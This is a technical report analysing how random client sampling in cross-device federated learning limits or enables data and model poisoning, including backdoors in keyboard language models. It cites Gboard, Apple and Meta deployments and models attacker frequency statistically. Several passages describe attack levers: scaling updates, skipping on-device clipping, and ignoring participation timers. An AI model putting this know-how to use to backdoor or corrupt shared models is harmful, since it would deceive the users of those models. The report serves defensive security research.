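# How per-round client sampling affects poisoning attacks on federated learning

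## How a federated round works and where an attacker enters

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server holds the model. The owners, often smartphone users, train copies on their own data and send back the changes, which the server merges into the shared model. Brendan McMahan and colleagues coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phone data in mind, which could improve features such as text entry but is often private, large or both. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType keyboard among the products that use the method.

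The server never sees the data on the phones, so it cannot check it. Someone who controls a few of the phones can use them to try to corrupt the shared model, which researchers call poisoning. But a large system trains on only a few hundred or a few thousand phones in each round, out of a pool of up to billions. The attacker's phones may miss many rounds, and honest phones keep changing the model in the meantime.

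Researchers differ widely on how serious the danger is. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called federated learning "generically vulnerable". Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found it "highly robust in practice". They disagree partly because Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied attacks that plant hidden behaviours in the model, while Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that try to lower its overall accuracy.

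### One round of training

A client is any device or organisation that trains on its own data and sends the server a result. The pool is the set of N clients that the server could select for a training task. Training typically takes between 500 and 10,000 rounds, and Avent and colleagues divide each round into five steps.

1. The server selects a cohort of n clients from those eligible at that moment. A phone might check in only when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
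2. The cohort downloads the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that each reduce the error on the local examples. The client's update is the difference between the weights it ends with and the weights it received.
4. The server collects the updates and averages them, sometimes dropping clients that are too slow to report.
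5. The server applies the average to the shared model, and the next round starts with a new cohort.

The usual rule for the last two steps is federated averaging. In the form that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, give it, with slightly different letters, it reads:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} d_k \, \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} d_k}$$

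Here $w_t$ are the weights of the shared model at the start of round t, and $w_{t+1}$ are the weights after it. $S_t$ is the round's cohort, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client k, and $d_k$ is the number of training examples that client k holds. The fraction is an average of the updates in which clients with more data count for more. If all clients hold the same amount, each update counts for 1/n of the average. The server multiplies this average by the server learning rate η (eta) before applying it to the model, so at η = 1 it applies the average unchanged.

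Both sums run over the cohort only, so a malicious client outside $S_t$ has no effect on round $t$. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) review backdoor attacks that several clients carry out together. They conclude that an attacker's real exposure to the model depends on the sequence of malicious updates that reach the server, not on the share of clients the attacker controls.

Training on every client in every round would have little advantage over training on a sample. McMahan and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated clients, most of which held examples of only two handwritten digits. A small network needed 3,275 rounds to reach 97% accuracy with one client per round and 664 with ten. Using all 100 instead of ten multiplied the computation per round by ten but cut the number of rounds by less than half, to 380.

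### Many devices or a few organisations

Federated learning has two settings, cross-silo and cross-device, and client sampling matters only in the cross-device setting. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, and there are at most about a hundred of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat all of them as taking part in every round, so the number of clients per round, n, equals the total number, N, and a malicious client is present in every round.

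In cross-device training the clients are phones or other consumer devices, and n is far below N. Avent and colleagues expect a typical device to take part in a given training task only once, if at all. They point out that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant here but have an enormous effect in a cross-silo group. To take part regularly in cross-device training, an attacker has to control many devices. This report's question, how sampling affects poisoning, concerns the cross-device setting.

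### What an attacker wants and what it can touch

Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse in general. The damage can be small. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches between 78% and 82% under attack. The operator may never notice, because they have no way to know what the accuracy should have been.

A backdoor changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves its general accuracy unchanged. Sun and colleagues give the harmless example of a keyboard model that suggests a particular restaurant's name after the words "my favorite restaurant is". The usual measure of success is backdoor accuracy, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output.

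An attacker can pursue either aim in two ways, which require different levels of access to a device. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, for instance by typing the restaurant sentence over and over, and the device then runs the official program on it. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the training software and writes the update directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model poisoning, including scaling up an update so that it survives the averaging. Theoretical work assumes the extreme case of Byzantine clients, which may send any update.

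Model poisoning is harder to carry out than data poisoning but stronger, because the attacker can send updates that honest software could not produce from any data. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit on M, the share of the pool that the attacker controls, at about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They based these limits on the literature and conversations with practitioners, not on a count of compromised phones. At 0.01%, an attacker would still control 100,000 phones in a pool of a billion.

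*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Google system for Gboard in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, instead of computing updates themselves as they did in the older system. The rounds then run on Google's servers, inside hardware that shields the data from the operator and lets outsiders verify which programs may process it. The paper is about privacy, but the change seems to matter for poisoning too. A compromised phone can no longer forge an update, although it can presumably still upload invented text. Each round still uses a cohort, now drawn from the stored uploads, so an attacker's data can still be missing from a round.

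### Three protections on the way to the average

Norm clipping limits how much one client can change the model in a round by capping the length of its update. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If the length ‖Δ‖ exceeds a bound τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/‖Δ‖. This shortens it to exactly τ but keeps its direction, so an attacker can still choose the direction. Shorter updates pass unchanged. In a test by Sun and colleagues on handwritten digits, about 90% of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds, and a bound of 3 largely stopped a backdoor attacker who was present every round, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

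Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits outliers. The trimmed mean, for example, takes each weight separately, sorts the cohort's proposed changes to it, discards the m largest and the m smallest, and averages the rest. Multi-Krum discards whole updates instead. In these rules, m should equal the number of malicious clients in the round, but under sampling that number varies between rounds and the server doesn't know it. Some rules also discard much of the information from honest clients. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on an image task without any attack, plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, while the original Krum rule, which keeps a single update, reached 46.9%.

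Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. In the scheme from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of phones agrees on a random mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. A single masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds up the whole cohort, so the server learns only the sum. This interferes with the other two protections, because the server can't sort individual updates or measure their lengths. Phones can clip their own updates, but a compromised phone can skip that step unless it has to prove cryptographically that it complied. In 2019, Sun and colleagues still regarded efficient proofs of that kind as a research problem.

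*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 federated learning platforms. All of them offer plain federated averaging, three list a robust aggregation rule, and more than half of the industrial ones lack secure aggregation.

### Dilution and erosion

Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that a naive attack fails because averaging cancels most of the malicious contribution and the model then quickly loses the backdoor. A model with a single weight w is enough to distinguish these two processes.

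Suppose training on honest data moves w towards 0, so that every honest client sends the update −0.1w. The backdoor works whenever w is above 0.5. The cohort has 100 clients with equal amounts of data, η is 1, and w starts at 0. One attacker in the cohort sends +10 and the other 99 clients send 0, so the average moves w to 0.1, a hundredth of the attacker's update. This weakening of a malicious update by honest updates in the same round is called dilution. In a cohort of 1,000, the same attack would move w by only 0.01.

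When the attacker is absent, every client sends −0.1w, so w falls from 0.1 to 0.09, then to 0.081, and after g rounds to 0.1 × 0.9^g. Half of the effect is gone after about seven rounds and nine tenths after 22. This weakening of an implanted behaviour by honest updates in later rounds is called erosion. Cohort size does not affect it here, because the average of identical honest updates is the same for any number of clients.

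An attacker can overcome dilution by scaling its update, but erosion can still remove the backdoor. If the attacker multiplies its update by 100, w jumps to 10 and the backdoor works at once, but w then shrinks by a tenth per round and drops below 0.5 in the 29th round after the attack. The backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds w stays above the threshold after the attacker's last update, is 28. Norm clipping with a bound of 10 would have cut the scaled update back to +10 and left w at 0.1.

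Without scaling, the attack's success depends on how often the attacker participates. If it sends +10 in every round, the updates add up faster than honest training removes them, and w passes 0.5 in the seventh round. If it sends +10 only every tenth round, w never gets much above 0.15 and falls back to about 0.06 each time before the attacker returns.

The steady loss of a tenth per round is an assumption that may not hold in real networks. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, most of the weights encode individual words, and a client changes only the ones for words in its own text. Training by honest clients may therefore barely weaken a backdoor tied to a rare sentence.

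Papers often use "dilution" and "erosion" interchangeably. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) credits its backdoor with resistance to "dilution by honest updates" over more than 1,000 rounds, but the malicious clients had already left, so the backdoor was resisting erosion. *STAIN-FL* (2026) calls one backdoor "fast-eroding" and another "dilution-resistant", though both labels describe how quickly the effect faded after the attack.

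To assess the threat to a real system, we therefore need evidence of how often the attacker participates, how much weight its updates carry in those rounds, and how much of their effect remains when it next participates. Many experiments assume how often the attacker participates. Sun and colleagues distinguish a random-sampling attacker, whose clients are sampled in the same way as everyone else's, from a fixed-frequency attacker, who is assumed to participate every round or every f-th round. Chen and colleagues object that fixed participation greatly exaggerates what an attacker can do.

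What remains of a backdoor after a gap can be measured only once the malicious updates have stopped. Lian and colleagues insist on this, calling success while poisoning continues "exposure, not persistence". How much persistence matters depends on what counts as a successful attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for even a single round, because they consider a security hole dangerous even if somebody later patches it. In the process that Avent and colleagues describe, however, users receive only the finished model, after testing, so a backdoor that honest clients have erased by then does not harm them.

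## What deployed systems disclose about client selection

How often an attacker takes part depends on how the deployed server selects phones. Google, Apple and Meta have each published papers on this. The papers deal with engineering and privacy, so they describe how often a phone gets to contribute, but not whether anyone has tried to abuse the system. They also cover few products, and nearly all the detailed figures come from Google's Gboard keyboard and one language model that Meta trained.

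### Pools, cohorts and rounds

Two papers with Google co-authors give rough ranges for the number of clients in the pool and in each round. Sun and colleagues expect a realistic pool to have at least ten million phones, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that pools range from a thousand to ten billion clients, with up to 5,000 selected per round.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) gave the first detailed account of a working system. Google's system handled about ten million phones a day across several apps at the time. A few hundred phones per round were enough for most models, because larger cohorts hardly sped up training. One next-word model for Gboard took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each over five days, and used data from 1.5 million people.

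Cohorts later grew to protect privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Gboard's move to differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about any one phone. With more phones in a round, the server can add more noise without making the model worse. The Gboard team settled on at least 6,500 phones per round, which is above the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues gave. Meta's system, described in *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), trained a next-word model on a pool of nearly 100 million Android phones but changed the model after every 100 updates.

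| Training run | Pool | Updates per change to the model | Rounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard next-word model, 2019 | 1.5 million people contributed | a few hundred | 3,000 | Bonawitz and colleagues |
| Gboard next-word models, 13 runs | 0.83 to 16.6 million per language (estimated) | at least 6,500 | 530 to 3,600 | Xu and colleagues |
| Gboard Japanese model, older system | 35.5 million available over 38 days | 6,500 | 3,000 | Daly and colleagues |
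| Gboard Japanese model, new system | 17.8 million uploads | 6,500 | 3,000 | Daly and colleagues |
| Meta next-word model, asynchronous | nearly 100 million | 100 | no fixed rounds | Huba and colleagues |

Google trains a separate model for each language and region, so the pool for a training task is much smaller than the number of people who have the app. A cohort of 6,500 is 0.04% of the estimated pool for Brazilian Portuguese and 0.8% of the pool for Portuguese in Portugal. Both shares are above the range that Sun and colleagues gave, in which a round would use at most 0.01% of the pool.

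An attacker also needs fewer devices to control a given share of a small pool. For the model used in Portugal, 83 phones are enough to hold 0.01% of the pool. The damage would be limited to people who type in that language and region.

### From an eligible phone to a counted update

Google, Apple and Meta all require a phone to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network. A phone that stops meeting these conditions drops out. Google's 2019 system also required a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes an Apple system that also limits participation to phones whose owners have opted in to data collection.

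In Google's 2019 system, tens of thousands of phones might check in during one time window. The server picked a few hundred by reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample of fixed size from a stream of unknown length, so each phone connected at that moment had an equal chance of being picked. The server sent the others a time to try again.

The server did not count every selected phone's update. Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a typical round because of errors, lost connections or owners starting to use their phones. To make up for this, the server usually invited 130% of the number it needed and ignored the slowest. The supplement to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* reports that, of about 1.5 million training sessions, 75% ended with an accepted update, 22% finished too late, and 2% broke off partway.

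Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that drop-out affects honest and compromised phones equally and so doesn't affect an attack. This assumption holds only if compromised phones behave like honest ones. An attacker can leave its phones on a charger and, if it writes its updates directly, skip the slow training. If all its updates arrived in time while a quarter of the honest sessions failed, its share of the counted updates would be up to a third larger than its share of the invitations.

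Apple's system leaves most of the selection to the phone. Each phone periodically downloads a list of available tasks and picks one at random, with probabilities that the server sets. The server collects results until it has enough or time runs out, and ignores any that come later. This is simpler than Google's method, but the random choice happens on a device that an attacker might control. A phone with altered software could presumably choose the same task every time.

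Google and Apple both try to keep out altered phones through attestation, a check that the device and its software are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues say that this gives "some protection" against poisoning by compromised devices, but that it does not stop an attacker who runs many unmodified phones and feeds them misleading data.

### Which phones get picked

Most analyses of poisoning assume uniform sampling, in which every phone in the pool is equally likely to be selected in every round. Bonawitz and colleagues note that federated averaging also assumes this and that their system may violate the assumption. The operator has little control over which phones are available, so Xu and colleagues chose their privacy method partly because it works without uniform sampling.

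A phone's chance of being selected depends partly on the time of day. Phones are more likely to be idle and charging at night, and in a mostly American pool Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest. If a server needs 500 phones for a round, each phone has a 1.25% chance of selection when 40,000 are waiting at night and a 5% chance when only 10,000 are waiting at midday. An attacker who keeps phones charging all day can enter the midday draws that most honest phones miss.

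A phone's location and hardware also affect whether its updates are used. In some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection, so their phones hardly ever qualify. Slow phones may qualify, but their updates are lost if the server discards late ones. Huba and colleagues found that the slowest phones often held the most training data. Discarding late updates raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 48 to 73 for the people with the most data. If a backdoor targets phrases that occur mainly on such phones, training on honest clients' updates may be slow to correct it.

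The Japanese Gboard model shows how uneven selection can be. Over 38 days on the older system, 35.5 million phones were available, but only 8.5 million, or 24%, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. The 3,000 rounds had room for 19.5 million contributions, so the phones that contributed took part 2.3 times on average. If those contributions had been spread uniformly at random across the available phones, about 42% would have contributed at least once. Daly and colleagues confirm that the older system favoured phones that were available more often or at unpopular times.

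An attacker's phones, if always available, would therefore have been picked more often than their share of the pool suggests. How much more often cannot be determined from these figures, because Daly and colleagues report how many phones contributed but not how often each one did. For Gboard, however, the maximum can be estimated from the limits on how soon a phone may participate again.

### What a return limit does

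To protect privacy, Gboard limits how often each phone contributes, since a model can reveal more about a phone that contributes many times. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) defines the rule formally. Each participant's contributions must be at least b rounds apart, where b is the minimum separation, and no participant can contribute more than k times in total.

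Xu and colleagues put a timer on each phone. After contributing, a phone must wait between 48 and 144 hours, depending on the model, before it can be selected again. The number of rounds in that period depends on how fast training runs. For the Spanish model in Spain, an earlier 24-hour timer kept contributions from the same phone at least 313 rounds apart, and a 144-hour timer raised this minimum to 526. The minimum could not exceed about 647 rounds, because with 4.21 million phones and 6,500 selected per round, every phone has contributed by then and the server has to reuse them.

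Xu and colleagues also list the maximum number of times one phone could have contributed to each model. Comparing this maximum with the average number of contributions per phone gives an upper bound on how much an attacker could gain by keeping a phone always available.

| Next-word model | Timer | Average contributions per phone | Most that one phone could make | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain) | 144 hours | 2.9 | 3 | 1.0 |
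| Portuguese (Brazil) | 144 hours | 1.4 | 3 | 2.1 |
| English (US) | 48 hours | 1.4 | 7 | 5.0 |
| English (India) | 96 hours | 1.1 | 6 | 5.5 |

The averages here are the number of rounds times 6,500, divided by the estimated pool, so they are only as accurate as the pool estimates. The Indian English model has the highest ratio of the 13 runs. The true advantage is probably smaller than the ceiling, because a phone reaches the ceiling only if it is selected each time its timer runs out. Even so, an attacker with 0.01% of the phones might have supplied up to about 0.05% of the updates to the American model, but hardly more than 0.01% of those to the Spanish one.

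A return limit also makes an attacker with a single phone wait many rounds between turns. The shortest wait was 54 rounds for the Portuguese model in Portugal and 909 for the Brazilian one. An attacker with many phones can take part more often because each phone has its own timer.

The timer's weakness is that it runs on the phone. It restricts an attacker who only poisons the data, because the official software still enforces it. An attacker who has replaced that software could ignore the timer, and the server might not detect this, because Google designed the system so that phones take part anonymously. Xu and colleagues limit their privacy guarantee to "well-behaved clients". To limit poisoning, the timer therefore depends on attestation to keep altered software out.

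### Systems without rounds

Meta's Papaya can also train in conventional rounds, but Huba and colleagues recommend its asynchronous mode. The server keeps a set number of phones training at once, up to 2,600 in their tests. When one finishes or fails, another immediately replaces it. The server changes the model once 100 updates arrive, whichever phones they come from, and gives less weight to updates based on an old version of the model. *Green Federated Learning* (2023) describes a company's production system with the same design.

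This reduces dilution. A malicious update is averaged with 99 others instead of several thousand, so it has more influence on that one change to the model. But erosion speeds up, because the model changes more often. With 2,300 phones training at once, Papaya updated the model about 30 times as often as it did in conventional rounds, giving honest phones more chances to undo the damage before a particular phone returns.

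When a server takes updates in order of arrival, a phone that finishes quickly frees a place for another. In a pool of 100 million, that place will usually go to a different phone, so being fast rarely lets the same phone take part repeatedly. A simulation with few clients can favour the fast ones. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a related design in which the fastest clients can take part in every change to the model, and assumes an attacker that prepares its updates faster than any honest client can train. Its preliminary test had 60 clients.

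Huba and colleagues checked for such a bias by comparing the phones that contributed in asynchronous mode with those that contributed when the server waited for every selected phone. The two distributions differed by at most 0.09 percentage points. When the server used rounds and discarded late updates, the difference was 6.6 points. Asynchronous training therefore removed the bias against slow phones, but not the advantage of being available often, because both groups came from phones that were idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Papaya's phones keep a record of their past participation to make selection fairer, but that record, like Gboard's timer, is stored on the device.

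### Collecting the data before training

Google's new system for Gboard removes much of the advantage a device gains from being constantly available, because the server has all the uploads before training starts and chooses which to use in each round. For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. They came from more than twice as many phones as the older system had reached in 38 days.

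The server spreads the uses of each upload as far apart as possible. In an English model with 11.8 million uploads and 5,000 rounds, it used each upload about 2.8 times on average and never more than three times, so no upload could be used much more than average. At least 1,822 rounds separated uses of the same upload. Under the older system's 144-hour timer, one phone could have contributed eight times in the same number of rounds, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. Because the new schedule runs on the server, altered software on a phone can't evade it.

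An attacker can still gain a little at the collection stage. Most of the available phones that failed to upload in time had no suitable data. An attacker can invent suitable text and keep all its phones charging during those six days, so its share of the uploads may be somewhat larger than its share of the phones. After that, the attacker's presence in each round follows from its number of uploads, and uniform sampling is a better approximation than it was for the older system.

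### What software platforms offer

Companies without their own system can use existing software, but it offers little protection against poisoning. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use. The survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that little has changed. Of the 14 platforms it covers, three have a robust aggregation rule (IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower). The survey records no security guarantee for the other 11.

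The survey covers the software's features but doesn't show which ones operators turn on. Six of the 14 platforms, including Google's TensorFlow Federated, are only research simulators, and the survey omits the production systems behind Gboard, Papaya and Apple's devices. An operator using FedScope may never have turned on its robust rules, while another may have added its own protections.

The count may also understate the protection available. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which Chen and colleagues list under privacy, not security. In federated learning, differential privacy usually starts with norm clipping, because noise can hide a phone's contribution only if the size of that contribution is limited. For example, Google requires differential privacy for all new language models in its Gboard keyboard, so honest phones clip every update before the server averages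 them. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues published, however, the phone does the clipping, and altered software can skip it.

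## How often an attacker is drawn, and what share of the update it holds

If the server picks each cohort uniformly at random, how often an attacker takes part depends on the pool size N, the cohort size n, and the share M of the pool that the attacker controls. For example, the server might draw cohorts of 300 from a pool of 10 million phones, of which the attacker controls 0.01%, or 1,000 phones. These pool and cohort sizes are within the range that Sun and colleagues consider realistic, and 0.01% is the practical limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for the attacker's share in model poisoning.

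### Counting attackers in a cohort

Let A = MN be the number of compromised phones in the pool and X the number in one cohort. If every possible set of n phones is equally likely to become the cohort, the chance of exactly x compromised phones is the number of sets that contain x of them, divided by the number of all sets:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{A}{x}\binom{N-A}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The first factor in the numerator counts the ways to choose x of the attacker's phones, and the second counts the ways to fill the remaining places with honest ones. The formula gives the hypergeometric distribution, which applies because the server cannot pick the same phone twice in one round.

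Setting x to 0 gives the chance that the attacker misses the round:

$$P(X=0) = \frac{N-A}{N}\cdot\frac{N-A-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-A-n+1}{N-n+1} \approx (1-M)^n$$

Each fraction is the chance that the next phone is honest, given that all the earlier ones were. Taking 300 phones out of 10 million hardly changes the mix, so every fraction is close to 1 − M. The chance that at least one compromised phone takes part is therefore

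$$P(X \ge 1) \approx 1-(1-M)^n$$

In the worked case this is 1 − 0.9999^300, or 2.96%, which matches the exact formula to within 0.0001 percentage points. The approximation is less accurate in small simulations. With 100 clients, 10 of them compromised, and a cohort of 10, it gives 65%, while the exact answer is 67%.

The attacker is present in about 3% of rounds, nearly always with a single phone. Two or more of its phones are drawn together in 0.044% of rounds, or less than once in 2,000. This is a serious obstacle for attacks that need several clients at once. Some backdoor attacks split the trigger (the pattern that activates the backdoor) between several clients. Lian and colleagues note that the original image experiments with this method forced all the attackers into every round of a repeated attack. In the worked case, four or more of the attacker's phones would be drawn together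 in about one round in 31 million.

### Waiting for the next appearance

If the server draws each cohort independently, the attacker's waiting time follows a geometric distribution. The chance that it misses g rounds in a row is (1 − M)^(ng). The average wait is 1/0.0296 rounds, or about 34. Half of the waits end within 24 rounds, and one in 20 lasts longer than 100. In a training run of 2,000 rounds, the longest wait is typically around 150 rounds. If honest training removed a tenth of the malicious effect per round, as in the earlier example with a single weight, less than 3% would remain after 34 rounds.

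Over 2,000 rounds the server receives 600,000 updates, and about 60 of them come from the attacker. This number varies by chance, but in 19 out of 20 training runs it would lie between about 45 and 75.

An attacker with 0.1% of the pool, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning, has 10,000 phones. It is present in 26% of rounds and sends about 600 of the 600,000 updates. The share of rounds that include it rises a little less than tenfold because 3.7% of rounds now contain two or more of its phones. An attacker would need 1.5% of the pool, or about 152,000 phones, to be present in 99% of rounds.

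Experiments often replace these random appearances with a fixed schedule. To compare the two fairly, Sun and colleagues let a single attacker appear every 1/(Mn) rounds, or every 33 rounds here. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends such schedules on the grounds that the results vary less and are easier to compare between methods. A schedule keeps the expected number of malicious updates the same, but it removes the long gaps between appearances that give honest training the most time to undo the attack.

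Placing one attacker in every round can also put attackers in rounds that random sampling would leave without any. Sun and colleagues used cohorts of 30, so one attacker per round corresponds to attackers making up 3.3% of the pool. If clients were drawn at random from that pool, about 36% of rounds would have no attacker.

### A new phone almost every time

At least one of the attacker's 1,000 phones takes part every 34 rounds on average, but any given phone rarely does. The server picks a given phone with a probability of 300 in 10 million per round, so a phone takes part an average of 0.06 times over 2,000 rounds. In that time, about 58 of the attacker's phones take part at least once, and only one or two take part again. About 97% of the malicious updates therefore come from a phone that the server has not used before.

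Small simulations can draw an attacker far more often than the worked case does. *DOPA* (2025) simulates an attacker with a single client and a server that selects 10% of clients per round. Over the attack's 50 rounds, this client takes part five times on average, which *DOPA* calls "extremely sparse participation". A single phone in the worked case would need about 167,000 rounds to take part five times on average.

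Defences that judge clients by their past updates have few updates per client to judge when the pool is large. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposes one such defence, FoolsGold, which is designed to catch groups of fake clients. It compares clients' updates, including those from past rounds, and gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing in similar directions. To demonstrate the threat, the paper uses ten honest clients and one or two malicious ones, all of which trained in each of 3,000 rounds. In the worked case, a phone's history would nearly always be a single update, and a round would rarely include two of the attacker's phones whose updates could be compared.

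Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, use history differently. Their server forecasts the model each client will send and treats large departures from the forecast as suspicious. To show that honest clients are easier to forecast, they compared one honest and one malicious client that the server had selected in 50 consecutive rounds. When the server does not select a client, their method enters the current shared model in that client's record. In a pool of 10 million clients, most records would contain only these substituted models.

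*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) states as a theorem that a test needing at least m updates from a client fails if the client takes part fewer than m times during the observation period. In the worked case, a test needing only two updates from each phone over 2,000 rounds would fail for 99.8% of phones.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that stored histories would help. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that aggregation rules without memory cannot avoid an error proportional to the share of malicious workers, however long training lasts. Averaging each worker's updates over time solves this, but only if the same workers are malicious throughout. If different workers can be malicious in each round, the error remains under any rule.

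Phones that rarely return come close to that situation. But the proof requires at least four malicious workers in every round, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker who is usually absent.

A defence can avoid part of the problem by comparing a new client with other clients instead of with its own past. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks at how each client changed the normalization layers, a small set of weights that rescale signals inside a language model. The server stores the latest such changes from every client it has seen and uses their median as a reference, which can work even for a phone on its first appearance. But the method assumes permanent client identifiers, which Avent and colleagues say cross-device systems typically lack, and Li and colleagues tested it with only 200 clients.

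Designers of ordinary training methods face the same limit. *Federated Reconstruction* (2021) and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) both advise against methods in which clients keep information between rounds, partly because it would be out of date by the time a client took part again.

### The attacker's average share

When one of the attacker's phones takes part, its update makes up 1/300 of the average. Across all rounds, including those the attacker misses, its expected share is M, whatever the size of the cohort. Each place in the cohort goes to a compromised phone with probability M, so the expected number of compromised phones is nM. Each of them has a weight of 1/n:

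$$E\left[\frac{X}{n}\right] = \frac{nM}{n} = M$$

The cohort size affects only how much the share varies between rounds. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the variance as approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X}{n}\right) \approx \frac{M(1-M)}{n}$$

In the worked case, the standard deviation (the square root of this variance) is 0.058%, almost six times the mean, because the share is zero in 97% of rounds and at least 0.33% in the others. The next table keeps M at 0.01% and changes only the cohort size. Its last row uses Gboard's cohort size.

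| Cohort size n | Rounds with an attacker | Average wait | Average share when present | Average share over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 rounds | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 34 rounds | 0.34% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 11 rounds | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 6,500 | 48% | 2 rounds | 0.02% | 0.01% |

With a larger cohort, the attacker is drawn more often but has less effect each time. Over 2,000 rounds, its shares of the average add up to about 0.2 in every row of the table, the same total as if it had supplied a fifth of the average in only one round. If norm clipping limits each update to length τ and the server learning rate is 1, all the malicious updates together can directly move the model by at most about 0.2τ.

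The same total can still have different effects. If a backdoor works only when some weight is past a threshold, a small cohort gives the attacker a better chance of pushing the weight past it for a round or two, because the attacker moves the model further each time it is drawn.

The variance also matters for robust aggregation, which depends on how many attackers are in each round. Maric and Abbas simulated a pool of 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and set the aggregation rule's limit at a malicious share of 33%. With an average of four clients per round, more than 21% of rounds reached the limit.

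In large cohorts such imbalances practically disappear. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives an upper bound on the chance that the malicious share of a cohort reaches some level α above M:

$$P(X \ge \alpha n) \le e^{-n D(\alpha, M)}, \qquad D(\alpha, M) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{M} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-M}$$

If an attacker controls 0.01% of the pool, the upper bound on its probability of filling a third of a 300-phone cohort is below 10^−300. Because large groups of attackers are so unlikely, it is also easier to choose m, the number of values that the trimmed mean discards at each end. There is a 99% probability that none of 2,000 rounds would include more than two attackers, so m = 2 would be enough to cover them. Trimming removes only extreme values, so an attacker could still send moderate ones.

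A similar formula in *DROP* (2025) holds only if the attacker controls more than half of the pool, and attackers usually control a minority. It gives 1 − (4M(1 − M))^(n/2) as a lower bound on the chance that at least half of a cohort is malicious. With 20% of the pool malicious (M = 0.2) and a cohort of 20 (n = 20), that bound would be 99%, but the true chance is about 0.3%.

### When one update is enough

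The average share is a good guide only if the effect of each update is limited, and plain averaging doesn't limit it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no linear combination of the updates, such as an average, can tolerate even one Byzantine client. An attacker that wants the average to be U sends nU − V, where V is the sum of the other n − 1 updates.

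An attacker who doesn't know the other clients' updates can't choose the result as precisely as one who does, but can still ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues scaled a malicious update by an arbitrarily large number, such as 10^20, and report that selecting a single malicious client was then enough to prevent any further learning.

For such an attack, only the attacker's chance of being drawn matters, and this rises with cohort size. The attacker has at least an even chance of having taken part by round 24 with 300 phones per round, by round 7 with 1,000, and by round 2 with 6,500. With 300 phones, the attacker misses about 97% of rounds, but this only delays the damage, since the chance of missing all 2,000 is about 10^−26. In the simulations of Shejwalkar and colleagues, cohort size made a noticeable difference only for this kind of attack, which norm clipping prevents.

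### Several rounds in a row

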